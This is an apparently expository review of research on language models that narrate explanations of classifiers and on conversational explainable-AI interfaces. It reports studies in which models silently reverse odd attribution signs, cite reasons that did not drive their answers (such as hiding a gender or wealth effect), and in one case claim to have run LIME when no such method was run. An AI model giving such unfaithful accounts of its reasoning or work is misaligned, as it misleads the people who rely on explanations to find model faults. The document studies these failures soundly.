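An earlier paper, *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), directly tested whether narrators replace odd results with sensible ones. The researchers reversed the signs and the order of the SHAP values before passing them to four language models. An altered table might suggest, for example, that scoring goals hurts a football team's chance of an award. The models described at least 96% of signs correctly when the tables were genuine, but when the tables were altered, they changed 15 to 31% of the signs back without being told that anything was wrong.

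This is a serious problem for an interface that people use to find faults in a model. If the film classifier had wrongly learned to treat "thin" as praise, a positive score for "thin" would reveal the fault. But a narrator might report the score as negative because that makes more sense, and the user would miss the fault.

### Whether readers notice

For a 2025 workshop paper, *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues took 20 questions from real conversations about credit and diabetes models. They compared the original template answers with new ones from an OpenAI model (the paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). Nine experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5:

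| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, all answers | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Both experts and laypeople found the language model's answers much more useful, but the experts found them less accurate, especially the answers that reported SHAP values. The laypeople saw no clear difference in accuracy overall, and they preferred the language model's version even for the SHAP answers. Earlier work had found that chat explanations can increase overreliance.

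The correctness ratings are rough because the raters hardly agreed, even when Feustel and colleagues looked only at the three most consistent raters in each group. A technical fault also kept some participants from seeing the SHAP charts. The templates were fairly technical and unpolished, so better-written ones might have narrowed the gap in usefulness.

### World knowledge and the model's reasons

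A user who learns that the loan amount mattered will often ask why, and SHAP values don't explain that. In *Enhancing Model Transparency* (SIGDIAL 2024), Feustel, Rach and colleagues tried to fill this gap by giving a dialogue system a store of arguments about the subject. For a model that predicts who survived the Titanic, one argument was that women had priority for the lifeboats.

One of their sample conversations shows how this can go wrong. The system accepts a loan application and says the loan amount was the most influential value. The user asks why a high amount would improve the chances of acceptance, and the system replies that larger loans may be riskier for lenders and need stricter checks. That is true of lending in general, but it is a reason to refuse a large loan, so it doesn't explain why this model accepted one.

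In the study, 32 people each used the system twice, once with the arguments available and once without. Half of them used models that the researchers had broken by training them on reversed labels. People asked for the arguments in only 44% of the conversations that offered them. Those who asked for them with a broken model rated its decisions as more plausible than the others did, at 3.40 out of 5 against 2.44. The higher figure comes from only five ratings, and the difference could easily be due to chance. It does not support the paper's conclusion that such knowledge helps users judge a model, and it suggests that true statements about the world might make a bad prediction look reasonable.

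### Safeguards, from input to display

Some errors come from how the interface presents results to the language model that describes them. In the workshop study, the model received a description of a bar chart whose colours showed which way each feature pushed the prediction. It sometimes ignored the description and treated blue bars as negative. An interface can avoid this by passing a structured record for each word, containing the word, its score, its rank and the label it favours.

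Leaving out information that the narrator doesn't need also helps. In the student data, GPT-4o mini brought up health in 28% of the explanations for students in poor health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although it had been told in the prompt that the classifier had not used health. When Van den Bulck and colleagues removed health, sex and age from the prompt, the mentions of health almost disappeared. But removing personal details made the explanations less accurate in the employee data, where GPT-4o mini then misstated one of the employees' other values in 20 of 38 cases instead of 6.

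The prompt can also constrain what the narrator writes. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared a short prompt with a longer one that told the narrator to state each feature's rank and sign. The longer prompt raised sign accuracy from 77–92% to 96–99%, depending on the model, and improved rank accuracy even more. However, the same longer prompt did not stop the models from undoing the reversed signs.

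Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a case in which constraints achieved very little. They gave a small language model the four most important features of a loan application, told it to name at least three features and describe how they changed the risk, and turned off random sampling. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, and the amount was by far the largest reason for the high predicted risk. The explanation omitted the loan amount and attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans. All three had lowered the risk, and age was not among the four features the model was given. A single explanation from a weak model gives no error rate, but this one reads well and a loan officer could easily accept it.

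Software therefore has to check the text after the narrator writes it. Suppose the narrator writes "'Superb' mattered most, followed by 'thin', which also made the review more positive." A second language model reads this without seeing the scores and extracts the claims: "superb", rank 1, positive; "thin", rank 2, positive. Ordinary code compares this list with the tool's result and finds that "thin" has the wrong rank and sign. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues introduced this method, and in their test it flagged all 60 explanations written from scrambled tables and only one of 53 correct ones.

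If an accuracy score covers only the claims that the narrator makes, a text can leave out an awkward feature and still score perfectly. Pratama and Tseng also check that the text names the most important feature and no features that the narrator did not receive. If an explanation fails, they recommend showing a template instead.

The interface can also send the errors back for correction. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 explanations, and a checker run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 30 of them inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then revised them, and after two rounds 3 failed the check. The same checker guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so some of the improvement may come from text that was easier for the checker to read. For example, the word "slightly" in one explanation made the order of the features unclear, and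 the revision instead called a feature "the second most impactful". Such changes would also help human readers.

When He and Martens added another model to improve the text's flow, 25 to 28 of the final explanations were still inaccurate. This model sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, or reversing an effect to match common sense. An interface that polishes its replies should therefore check their accuracy last.

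These checks can't evaluate an invented causal story. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. Perplexity was higher for 42 of 47 statements they had deliberately made unreasonable, but it did not reliably rise for the explanations written from reversed tables, probably because the narrators had made the odd results sound sensible. The safest rule may be to forbid the narrator from giving reasons for a score unless a tool has tested them.

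Users can do some of the checking themselves if the interface shows the raw result beside the prose. A user who reads that "thin" helped the review can see −0.06 next to it. In the workshop study, the template answers referred to the chart on screen, while the language model's did not. Feustel and colleagues think this explains why laypeople rated the templates as more accurate for SHAP, but they did not test that explanation separately.

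Interfaces should label outside knowledge and show it separately from the explanation. In the diabetes system, buttons beside each factor open medical evidence that people verified in advance. Another panel shows the typical range of values for patients with the same prediction from the model alongside the range in clinical guidelines, so a doctor can see where the two differ. LLMCheckup puts search results under the heading "Potential relevant link". In Wang and colleagues' sample dialogue about players who knelt to pray, the link leads to an article about footballers taking the knee, a protest against racism. The mistake does little harm because the link is separate from the explanation, whereas a narrator could have included the protest in the model's supposed reasons.

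### Stating uncertainty and failed searches

The effects of "acting" and "thin" are so close in size that switching to log-odds reverses their order. Calling "acting" the second most important word is correct but suggests a clearer ranking than the scores support. "The other two words had small effects of similar size" would be better. Instead of leaving the wording to the narrator, the developer can set a minimum difference below which two scores are treated as equal in the reply.

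The reply should also identify the input that the result covers. Across 100 loan applicants, Pratama and Tseng found that income raised the predicted risk about as often as it lowered it. A reply could therefore be correct that income lowered one applicant's predicted risk, but it would be wrong to present this as a general rule. The four features given to their narrator accounted for only 72% of the total attribution on average, so a reply could add that other features made up the rest.

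Rewording "The classifier gives 'positive' a probability of 0.90" as "There is a 90% chance that this review is positive" turns a report of the model's output into a claim about the review. The change matters if the model is badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the outcome occurs. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, the average gap between the two was about 12 percentage points.

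When a search for a counterfactual fails, a template is better even if the interface normally uses narration, because the template lists only what the interface tried. A language model narrating without a result might make one up, as the Mistral models did when none of the features explained a student's predicted failure.

### Adjusting the wording to the user

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that language models can make explanations more accessible by adapting the terms and the amount of detail to each reader. LLMCheckup does this in a simple way. The user selects a level of expertise, and the system adds it to the prompt when the user asks what an operation does, as in "As a NLP beginner, could you explain what data augmentation is?"

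The published examples of answers about augmentation are not encouraging. The beginner's answer claims that nobody in the field seems to understand what augmentation is, then lists rotation, scaling and flipping, which are ways of altering images. An answer for another level of expertise starts with questions that it doesn't answer and includes a stray German word. The expert's answer is short and correct, and it names the tools that LLMCheckup uses to replace words with synonyms. Beginners, who are the least able to spot a mistake, therefore got the least reliable answer.

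The setting changes only these tutorials. Wang and colleagues warn that the rationales for individual predictions may not suit the user's level, and they leave that problem to future work.

### Suggesting the next question

Users who don't know which tools an interface has can't ask for them. LLMCheckup's suggestion mode proposes another operation after each reply. It sorts operations into categories, such as explanations and changes to the input, and picks one related to what the user has just done. It checks the history to avoid repeating a suggestion. It then compares the user's reply with stored examples of yes and no to determine whether the user has accepted.

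Wang and colleagues did not test the tutorials or the suggestions with users, so there is no evidence that either improves understanding. After showing the most important words, LLMCheckup suggests a rationale, because both are in the explanation category. If "superb" ranked highest, a rationale that praises the acting would seem to confirm the result without testing it. It would be more useful to suggest replacing "superb" and running the classifier again, but that operation is in a different category.

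## Checking a prediction by combining explanations

A user who asks for the most important word and then for a rationale has two explanations but hasn't tested either. To test them, the user has to edit the text and run the explained model again. LLMCheckup lets users type in any text, so they can do this without programming.

### The popcorn test

Suppose a user asks which word mattered most in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". The interface returns "superb", with a deletion score of 0.55. The user then asks why the review is positive, and the interface replies that the reviewer criticises the plot but praises the acting more strongly. The two replies seem to support each other, since "superb" praises the acting.

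The user then looks for an edit that would disprove the rationale. If the classifier predicted "positive" because the review praises the acting, the prediction should change when the praise is for something else. The user types "The plot is thin but the popcorn is superb". Most people would read this as mocking the film, so a classifier whose predictions depended on the film's merits should give "positive" a probability well below 0.50. The interface returns 0.89, almost the same as the original 0.90.

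The rationale is still a fair summary of the review, but it is wrong about the classifier, which appears to react to "superb" whatever the word describes. There are other possibilities, though. "Popcorn" might itself push this classifier towards "positive" and make up for the loss of "acting". Or any word of praise might have the same effect as "superb". The user runs three more texts to find out:

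| Text | If praise for the acting decides | If the word "superb" decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot is thin but the popcorn is superb" | Low | High | 0.89 |
| "The plot is thin but the popcorn is dull" | Low | Low | 0.19 |
| "The plot is thin but the acting is first-rate" | High | Low | 0.87 |
| "A superb waste of two hours" | Low | High | 0.78 |

The second text makes it unlikely that "popcorn" is a strong positive cue, because "dull" popcorn scores about the same as "dull" acting did earlier (0.20). The third shows that "superb" isn't the only word of praise that has this effect, and the fourth shows that praise counts even when it is sarcastic. The classifier seems to respond to words of praise and mostly ignore what they describe. Neither the attribution nor the rationale had shown this.

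The popcorn edit also casts doubt on one of the attribution scores. Deleting "acting" lowered the probability by 0.07, but replacing it with "popcorn" lowered it by only 0.01. Much of the 0.07 may therefore come from the broken sentence that deletion leaves.

### A procedure for testing an explanation

The same steps work for other predictions:

1. Turn the attribution or rationale into a claim about what the model will do. "It praises the acting" becomes "without praise for the acting, the prediction will change".
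2. Think of a rival explanation, and write a grammatical edit for which the two would lead to different results.
3. Write down the expected results before running anything.
4. Run the explained model on the edited text in a fresh context, and compare the probabilities as well as the labels.
5. Run a control, such as "dull" popcorn, to check that the new word isn't causing the result by itself.
6. Repeat the test on several other inputs.

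Step 3 guards against explaining away a result after seeing it. Without this step, a user who saw 0.89 could easily argue that popcorn is part of an evening at the cinema and that praising it amounts to praising the film.

Step 4 matters because an edit can have a large effect without changing the label. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) supports using the finer measure. The paper edited models' knowledge to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. Faithfulness measures with continuous scores were better at picking out the faithful explanation than those that gave only yes or no.

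For step 6, the user might find ten reviews that contain "superb" and change what the word describes in each. If nine of the ten predictions barely change, the pattern probably isn't limited to one sentence. If the explained model's answers to the same input vary, the user needs to run each version several times.

### Testing concepts instead of words

Software can carry out most of this procedure. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) begin with a test much like the popcorn one. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned the candidates' skills and traits in 85% of cases and their ages in 62%, but never their gender.

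The researchers then swapped only the genders. If the stated reasons had been accurate, the model would have kept choosing the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

To do this for a whole dataset, they used a second language model to list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept removed or changed. They collected 50 answers to each version. For each concept, they measured its *causal effect*, which is how far the answers shifted when the concept changed, and the share of explanations that cited it. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between the two.

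One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. The correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cited it was −0.34, but the 90% interval was wide, from −0.92 to 0.28, because there were only three concepts to compare.

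GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question could not be settled, and explained that it was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.56 and 0.75 on 30 questions of this kind, and between 0.30 and 0.50 on 30 medical exam questions. All three models are old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. But the method needs only a model's answers, so it works just as well on closed models.

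### When two explanations agree

Agreement between two explanations is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose an attribution method and a rationale each have a 60% chance of naming the most important word in a nine-word review. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the other eight words. If their errors are independent, they both name the right word 36% of the time and the same wrong word 2% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 8). So when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time.

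If the model that wrote the rationale had seen the attribution and copied its top word, the rationale and the attribution would always agree but be right only 60% of the time.

In LLMCheckup, a single model makes the prediction and writes both the rationale and the counterfactual. If that model has learned that film reviewers care about acting, it may mention acting in both explanations even if acting didn't influence its prediction. A gradient-based attribution doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, so agreement between an attribution and a rationale is stronger evidence than agreement between a rationale and a counterfactual.

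The prompt can also make explanations agree. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to list the decisive words and then edit them, the rationale and the counterfactual were bound to match. The edits looked more sensible but didn't flip the prediction more often, so the researchers concluded that the edits reflected the prompt's structure rather than what drove the model's decision.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes a more direct check, which runs an attribution method on the model's answer and again on its explanation, then compares which input words influenced each. A model can do well on other consistency tests even when its answer and explanation depend on different words.

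### When they disagree

Explanations sometimes disagree because of an error. In a sample conversation that Feldhus and colleagues published for InterroLang, the user asks about a passage on US highways. One reply gives the classifier's original prediction as "True", with a probability of 99%, but a later reply about the same passage gives it as "False", so at least one of the replies must be wrong.

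More often, two explanations disagree because they describe different things. Teofili and colleagues give the example of a model that decides the records for two cameras, a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, do not match. An attribution gives the two model names scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and the two sensor descriptions 0.2 and 0.01. A counterfactual changes "D850" to "D750", which makes the records match. The D850 name has only 40% of the total score (0.6 ÷ 1.51), less than the other name. But the explanations can both be right, because the mismatch involves both names and changing either one removes it.

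### Attributions and counterfactuals for matching records

That example comes from the team's study of *entity resolution*, published in June 2026. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The researchers studied explanations of decisions by three language models that read the tabular records as text: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. They used seven public datasets and three synthetic ones that the models could not have seen in training. For each pair of records, a model gave its decision, a score for every feature and a counterfactual. The researchers tried three prompts: plain instructions, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and ten worked examples.

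They measured the overlap between attributions and counterfactuals in two ways. One was the share of the total score that belonged to the fields the counterfactual had changed, which is 40% in the camera example. The other was the share of changed fields that were among the top-scoring ones. The ranges below cover the three prompts:

| Model, as labelled in the study's chart | Share of total score on changed fields | Share of changed fields among the top-scoring |
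|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 72–78% | 32–37% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 28–43% | 14–36% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6–34% | 1–45% |

The labels on the first two rows may be swapped. The study's text describes Claude as the model with the most agreement, and its comments on how each prompt affected the two models fit the numbers only if the labels are switched. With either labeling, the overlap was far from complete. It was even smaller for individual words, with at most 5% of the changed words among the top-scoring ones. The study doesn't report how much overlap random choices would produce. That could be a lot for whole fields, because most of the datasets have only three to eight fields.

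The rankings also depended on the prompt. For Claude and Llama, attributions from two prompts often had a rank correlation between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 the correlation averaged about 0.6. With two of the prompts, Claude's attributions were much less faithful when its decision was wrong, which is when a user most needs them.

The researchers compared these self-explanations with post-hoc methods, which run the model on many altered records. One of these methods, CERTA, copies values from a third record into one of the pair until the decision flips. To test the attributions, the researchers removed the top-ranked features and measured how well the model still performed. Lower scores mean a more faithful ranking. The post-hoc methods scored below 0.1, and the self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32. For whole fields, 63 to 81% of the models' own counterfactuals flipped the decision,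 compared with 82 to 100% for the post-hoc methods. CERTA's counterfactuals were always valid, as expected, because it builds them from observed flips.

CERTA's attributions and counterfactuals also agreed with each other more than the ones the models wrote themselves. CERTA calculates both from the same set of altered records, so some agreement is automatic. But those records show what the model did when its input changed, so this is less of a problem than having one model write both explanations.

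Post-hoc methods need many runs. The team's hybrid method, Ellmer, asks the model for attributions with all three prompts, keeps the features that come up most often, and has a post-hoc method search only those. It came close to the full methods in quality while using 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. Much like the popcorn procedure, it uses the model's self-explanation to choose what to test and new runs to provide the evidence, but software designs the edits.

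The researchers also asked each model how it had produced its explanations, and read 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formula, but in several replies it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or said they came from simple rules. Llama described different methods for different records, including word-embedding similarity and counting shared words. Claude consistently said it had compared the records field by field, using a rule inspired by LIME, and had not run LIME itself.

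None of the models had run a formal attribution method. Claude's account was the most believable, but it was also a self-explanation, and repeating it 20 times doesn't show that it was true.

### InterroLang's simulation study

Another way to judge a combination of explanations is *simulatability*, or how well someone who has seen them can predict the model's output. Feldhus and colleagues tested this for InterroLang with six participants, four of whom had co-written the paper. Each participant saw nine randomly chosen texts, three for each of the system's classifiers. For each text, they saw up to six kinds of explanation in random order, and after each one they could guess the classifier's label or ask for the next.

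| Explanation | Correct guesses | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 94.7% | 68.4% |
| Token attribution | 91.4% | 82.9% |
| Sentence attribution | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Similar examples | 88.5% | 61.5% |
| Counterfactual | 85.0% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial example | 84.0% | 56.0% |

Participants took almost four turns on average to reach a guess. The researchers conclude that one explanation is rarely enough, and suggest that users form hypotheses from attributions and rationales, then check those hypotheses with counterfactuals and adversarial examples.

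The study gives this advice little support, though the advice is sensible. A participant's guess counted towards every explanation that they had used and rated for that text, so readers can't tell from the table whether a rationale helped or an attribution seen just before it did. The samples were also tiny. With only 54 texts in total, 94.7% must be 18 correct guesses out of 19 or 36 out of 38, and 85.0% must be 17 out of 20 or 34 out of 40. The difference between rationales and counterfactuals is therefore only a few wrong guesses. No group was limited to one explanation, so the study couldn't show that using several works better than using one.

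The paper also does not report how well participants guessed the classifier's answers without an explanation. Participants could read the text, so someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct answer would match the classifier whenever it was right, about 72% of the time on the yes/no questions and 81% on hate speech. Hong and Roth tested people without explanations in their own study. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 82%, depending on how the researchers had made the questions, and adding explanations changed it by between −2 and +6 percentage points.

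The explanations in InterroLang may also have revealed the answer. The model that wrote the rationales saw the classifier's label, so a rationale that lists the insults in a tweet leaves little doubt that the label was "offensive". The paper describes the label as hidden during this test. But in its sample conversation, the replies with counterfactuals and adversarial examples state the predicted label, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers hid it.

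*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a way to deal with both problems. The method measures how much explanations improve guesses compared with the input alone, separately for explanations that give away the label by themselves and those that don't, and then averages the two results. For example, if 80 leaking explanations raise accuracy by 25 points and 20 others raise it by 5, the ordinary average is 21 points, but the adjusted score is 15.

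They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another gave the label away. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects that it is unclear why averaging the two groups would solve the problem. It instead provides explanations while the guesser is learning about the model and withholds them during the test.

Two of InterroLang's creators later helped show how misleading such scores can be. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models guessed the classifier's labels for a set of texts, half of which it had labelled wrongly. Always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the class names, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without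 any information about the classifier. Explanations usually made only a small difference to the scores.

The researchers then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so the guessers would have to use the explanations. The best "explanation" was then just the original class name, which doesn't describe how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline like this and testing on many of the classifier's errors. Without such controls, we can't tell from InterroLang's figures how much its explanations helped.

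### What these checks can and can't find

Testing edits works best for showing that a model relies on a particular cue, such as a word of praise or a candidate's gender. It can also expose unstable predictions. In InterroLang's sample conversation, the question is whether there is an interstate "that goes coast to coast". Replacing "goes" with "die" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves little doubt about its meaning. The classifier nevertheless switches from "True" with a probability of 99.0% to "False" with 99.7%, so its high confidence in the original answer did not mean that the prediction was stable.

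With similarity search, the user may also find mislabelled data. Suppose a search for "A superb waste of two hours" returns four sarcastic reviews from the classifier's training data, three of which people had labelled positive. The user has found likely labelling errors, which may explain the classifier's behaviour. To confirm this, a developer would have to correct the labels and retrain the classifier.

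A few tests can't establish how often a model goes wrong. If a user tries the popcorn edit on ten randomly chosen reviews and the prediction never changes, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The user would need 59 such results to bring that limit below 5%. Reviews picked because they looked suspicious can't be used for this kind of estimate.

The user also has to think of the right hypothesis, because an explanation can pass every test they run and still leave out the main cause. If the film classifier favours long reviews, users won't discover this by changing one word at a time. Attribution scores for separate words may not suggest it either, and a rationale is unlikely to mention length because people don't consider it a good reason to call a review positive.

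Finally, none of these tests shows whether the prediction is correct. The film classifier ignores what the praise describes, but it is probably right to classify "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as a favourable review. Conversely, a fact-checking model might pass every test of its stated reasons and still be wrong because the evidence it relied on was false.

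## Testing the interface with users

The popcorn test exposes the film classifier's fault only if a user thinks of it, runs it and reads the result correctly. Researchers study how people use a conversational explanation interface by giving it to participants and measuring how well they do. The studies measure different outcomes, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

The film classifier reacts to words of praise whatever they describe. For its users, the outcomes would be:

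- *Finding an answer*: the user can say which word got the highest attribution score.
- *Understanding the model*: the user can predict that the classifier will label "The plot is thin but the popcorn is superb" positive.
- *Detecting errors*: the user notices that the classifier gets sarcastic reviews wrong.
- *Relying on it appropriately*: the user accepts the label for an ordinary review and rejects it for "A superb waste of two hours".

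Most of the evidence comes from tabular and image models and may not apply to language models. InterroLang's simulatability study did use text classifiers, but it didn't compare the chat with any other interface.

### Finding an answer

TalkToModel's user study is the best evidence that chat is convenient. Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, using a tabular model that predicts diabetes. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with each interface, and could choose "Could not determine".

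| | Health workers: dashboard | Health workers: chat | Trained in machine learning: dashboard | Trained in machine learning: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

The health workers answered about 79% of the questions correctly with the chat and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. They were also about twice as fast with the chat, taking a median of 76.3 seconds per question compared with 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

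For example, participants could answer whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient by reading the tool's ranking. If the attribution method had ranked the two features wrongly, anyone who copied the mistake would still have scored a point. The 91.8% therefore measures how well people retrieved the tool's output, not whether that output was faithful to the model.

Much of the dashboard's disadvantage came from navigation. The health workers made 47.4% of their dashboard mistakes on two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features, whereas in the chat they only had to type the question. A better-designed dashboard might have narrowed the gap.

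The 13 participants with machine-learning training made no mistakes on the questions they answered by chat, but only 7 said they would be more likely to use the chat than the dashboard in future. One participant preferred to reach a conclusion from the data rather than get an instant answer from the chat.

### Understanding the model

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested, before building a chatbot, whether conversation would help people understand explanations. They ran a *Wizard-of-Oz* experiment, in which participants think they are talking to a program but a person writes the replies.

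The study used image classifiers. Its 120 participants saw five images that three networks had all classified in the same way, along with highlighting that showed which parts of the image had mattered to each network. From the highlighting alone, they had to pick the network that would be most accurate on new images. Half of them then discussed an explanation with a human expert, for 15 minutes on average, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading about it. Afterwards, everyone took the test again. These are the shares of correct choices before and after:

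| Attribution method | Conversation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
| Grad-CAM, which uses gradients | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |

At first, the participants could hardly use LIME's explanations, scoring close to the 33% expected from guessing. Conversation helped with both methods, and extra reading made little difference.

However, the researchers chose images for which the more accurate networks had more sensible explanations, because they wanted to know whether people could use an informative explanation. Participants could therefore do well by choosing whichever highlighting looked most plausible, and the test couldn't show how they would respond to a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Conversation also raised their trust in the explanation methods by almost 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, while reading changed it by at most 0.2 points.

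Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, repeated the test with an automated system called EMCEE. They trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles both images and text, on conversations it had generated itself, after filtering out replies that looked false. Each of sixty people either talked to EMCEE, talked to the original LLaVA-1.5 or read on their own. Averaged over four attribution methods, correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with LLaVA-1.5 and from 45% to 47% with reading. Each person judged five images, so EMCEE's users got about one more right on average than before. Only five people in each group tried each attribution method, so the results for individual methods are very rough.

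EMCEE's users improved even though some of its answers were wrong. Three annotators checked a sample of 30 replies and on average judged 83% of them factually correct. Trust in the explanations still rose more in the EMCEE group than in the other two, for every attribution method.

In both image studies, the people who read on their own had nobody to answer their questions, so the conversation groups may have improved simply because they received more information. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem in a study of a model that predicts from tabular data whether someone earns more than $50,000. One group clicked on ready-made questions and got the answers in a chat window, while the other saw all the same explanations at once in a static report.

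Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people. They then studied the model and predicted how it would classify the same ten people. The two groups started with similar scores, but the group that had asked questions predicted the model better at the end (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the question group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the interface made no difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model.

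The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or rushed, and also those who justified their final predictions by "work-life balance", a random attribute the researchers had added to the data. This last group may have been careless, but they may also have misunderstood the model, and the study was measuring how well people understood it. The two groups being compared stayed almost equal in size, so a large bias is unlikely.

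Within the question group, understanding correlated strongly (0.51) with asking questions about single features, such as what would happen if one value changed and the others stayed the same. Yet the best and worst performers both rated the what-if question as the least useful. An interface that chose its suggested questions by user ratings might therefore drop one of the most informative questions. However, more diligent participants may have both asked more of these questions and learned more in other ways.

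Clicking on questions gives users some control over what they see. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether control helps when everyone has access to equivalent information. In the laboratory study, 64 students explored a tabular model built on artificial data, with features labelled only by letters so that general knowledge wouldn't help. Everyone could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings, a second got random settings, and a third used sliders to choose which features the counterfactuals should change.

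People with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but did not learn more. Average understanding scores were 7.7 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random ones and 7.4 with sliders, and the differences were not significant. The slider group was the most frustrated. With about 21 people per group and a simple task, Kölmel and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference. Their software had a chat function, but they didn't use it, so the result applies to user control and not to conversation.

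A study of scientific writing is closer to language models. Shen and colleagues' ConvXAI (2023) gave writers explanations through conversation, which improved their productivity and the quality of their sentences, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary. But a writer can improve a sentence by following good advice without understanding the model that gave it.

### Spotting the model's errors

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked whether chat helps people find and correct a model's mistakes. They trained a tabular model to predict bike rentals but deliberately gave it too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Participants could recognise these patterns without special knowledge.

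All 42 participants saw the model's predictions and plots of how each feature affected them. For help with the plots, one group could chat with an assistant built on an OpenAI language model, and the other had a panel of fixed questions and answers. Both groups practised with feedback on 16 examples, half of which were chosen because the model did badly on them. Then they made predictions for new examples without help and answered multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

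Both groups beat the model. Their predictions missed the true number of rentals by 99 on average, and the model's missed by 121. Neither form of help did clearly better. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for the effect of chat, calculated from the reported means and test statistics:

| Measure | Chat | Fixed panel | Range for the effect of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | −9 to +15 points |
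| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | −7 to +13 points |
| Average prediction error | 100.7 rentals | 97.9 rentals | 10 lower to 15 higher |

Guessing would score 20% on the questions about how the model works and 17% on those about its errors. Participants had therefore learned something, but they missed most of the model's errors.

The study is a pilot for a larger one, and it can rule out only large effects. A gain of 30 percentage points, like the health workers' gain with TalkToModel, would be very unlikely on either set of questions, but the results don't rule out a gain of 10 points. Chat might also have reduced the prediction error by as much as 10 rentals, which is nearly half of the participants' improvement on the model. Kruschel and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the effect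 they observed was small. But with only 42 participants, the study could have observed a small effect even if the effect in the population is large enough to be useful.

The pilot also had no group that worked without the chat or the panel, so it can't show whether either was useful. Participants may have beaten the model by using common sense about cycling and the weather, or by averaging the model's prediction with their own guess, which often reduces error even if neither is very good.

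In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues (2025) extended their earlier experiment. They added general arguments about the subject and models with a much cruder fault, caused by training on reversed labels. Eighty people asked about tabular models of credit and diabetes risk, and each had one conversation with the arguments and one without.

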